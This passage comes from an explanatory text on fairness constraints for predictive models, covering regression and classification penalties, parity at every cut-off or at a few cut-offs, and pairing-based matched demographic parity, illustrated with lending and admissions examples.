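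| Income, Adult data (classification) | .842 | .769 | 150 s | 141 s |

In regression, the energy penalty gave better results than the competing methods. In classification, it mostly matched the best competing method and took a small fraction of the time. That competing method ran out of memory on the Adult data, so the last row shows a different one. But on the COMPAS data, a simpler linear classifier scored higher than the linear version of the energy method (.625 against .605) and trained in less than half a second.

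These scores summarize performance over a range of penalties, but a developer who has to meet a tolerance needs a single model. The developer has to train models with several penalty weights, use new data to measure each one by the distance that the criterion specifies, and choose the most accurate of those within the tolerance.

### Bounds at every cut-off

Agarwal and colleagues offer a way to directly limit the Kolmogorov distance between each group and the whole population, using their criterion described earlier. The limit has to hold at infinitely many cut-offs between 0 and 1, so they first round scores to a grid, such as tenths. For the error measures they consider, rounding changes the error by at most one step of the grid.

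They then turn the problem into yes-or-no classification. Giving someone a score of .6 amounts to answering yes to "should this score be at least z?" at .1, .2 and so on up to .6, and no at the four higher cut-offs. Each answer raises or lowers the prediction error by a known amount, and standard software can train a classifier to minimize the sum of these amounts. If too many members of a group get a yes at .5, the method adds a penalty for each yes to that group at .5 and trains again. It keeps revising the penalties until the gaps at all the cut-offs are within the tolerance, apart from a small error.

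The method works with many kinds of model, and it needs a person's group when making a prediction only if group membership is one of the model's inputs. However, the result is a random mixture of models. The computer picks one of the models at random for each applicant, so someone who applied twice could get two different scores. A bank might find that hard to defend to a customer.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest using the method to see how much accuracy the model would lose at each tolerance. If it would lose a lot, they advise looking for the reason, since the developer may need better data or additional characteristics instead of a different penalty, as in the earlier example of the older job applicants.

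### Parity at a few cut-offs

If only a few cut-offs matter, the developer can leave most predictions unchanged. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) require the same share of each group to fall below each of a few chosen cut-offs, or the groups to have equal values at a few ranks, such as the median. They note that British and European rules on pay reporting also focus on medians and quartiles.

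Their method starts from a trained model and calculates a charge, positive or negative, for each group and each cut-off. The new prediction for a person in group s is the value y that minimizes

(share of the population in s) × (y − original prediction)² + the charges for all cut-offs at or above y.

The penalty is the same for everyone in a group who is below the cut-off, while the first term grows with the size of the move, so only people already close to the cut-off are worth moving. Suppose a lender approves scores above .5, which accepts 50% of one group and 40% of another, and the developer wants both rates to be 45%. In the second group, the highest-scoring rejected applicants, who make up 5% of the group, move to just above .5. In the first group, the lowest-scoring approved applicants, also 5% of their group, move down to .5. Nobody else's score changes.

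Charpentier and colleagues prove that the remaining gap at the chosen cut-offs shrinks as the calibration sample grows, however good or bad the original model is. The calibration sample is easy to collect because it doesn't need true outcomes. In simulations and on data about crime in US communities, they find that enforcing parity at three quartiles generally distorts predictions less than matching the whole distributions.

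The criterion ignores how predictions are distributed between the cut-offs. Suppose the developer requires equal shares at or below $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000. One group could have a quarter of its predictions at each of $21,000, $41,000, $61,000 and $81,000, and the other a quarter at each of $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000. This meets the requirement, but the first group is $19,000 behind at every rank. Charpentier and colleagues warn that a badly chosen list of cut-offs can hide such disparities, and that firms could use one to comply only superficially. They recommend publishing the list and testing how the results change with other cut-offs. The lender's adjustment also stops working if the lender moves its cut-off well above .5, because the original gap remains there.

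### Who is paired with whom

Every method so far targets the outcome distributions of whole groups, so two models that meet the tolerance equally well can treat individuals very differently. Ghassemi and colleagues give the example of a lender that approves half of all men and half of all women.

| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
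| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Adjusting the model for demographic parity would change nothing here, although women are 20 points behind men at every income level. Ghassemi and colleagues propose adding their measure of the distances within levels, described earlier, as a penalty during training. The resulting model doesn't need the applicant's sex as an input when it makes a prediction.

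*Fairness Through Matching* points out more generally that when a model gives two groups exactly the same distribution of predictions, we can pair each member of one group with a member of the other so that partners always get the same prediction. The pairing shows how the model achieves parity. Suppose each group has four applicants, with test scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90, and a college admits two from each. If it admits those with 80 and 90 in both groups, we can pair people with identical scores. If it admits those with 80 and 90 from the first group but those with 60 and 70 from the second, the admission rates are still equal, but every admitted applicant from the first group has a partner who scored lower, by 20 points on average, and the best applicants in the second group are rejected.

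In the paper's method, the developer therefore chooses the pairing first and then trains the model to keep the average difference between partners' predictions small. The paper calls this criterion matched demographic parity. If partners' predictions differ by at most ε on average, W1 between the groups is also at most ε, because W1 is the average difference under the pairing that makes it smallest. But a small W1 does not guarantee a small difference between partners. In the second version of the college example, W1 is zero even though partners with identical test scores always get opposite decisions.

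Any pairing that matches the two groups completely can produce parity in this way, even one that pairs the strongest applicants with the weakest, so a careless choice can lead to an unreasonable model. The paper recommends two pairings. The first pairs people whose characteristics are as similar as possible, much like the pairing in Dwork and colleagues' theorem about individual fairness. In the experiments, this gave more equal treatment within subsets of the groups, which ordinary methods for parity often neglect. The second pairs people who are similar in both characteristics and true outcomes. The resulting models predicted more accurately and came closer to equalized odds, but treatment within subsets was less equal than with the first pairing. With either pairing, the developer again has to decide how much each characteristic counts toward similarity.
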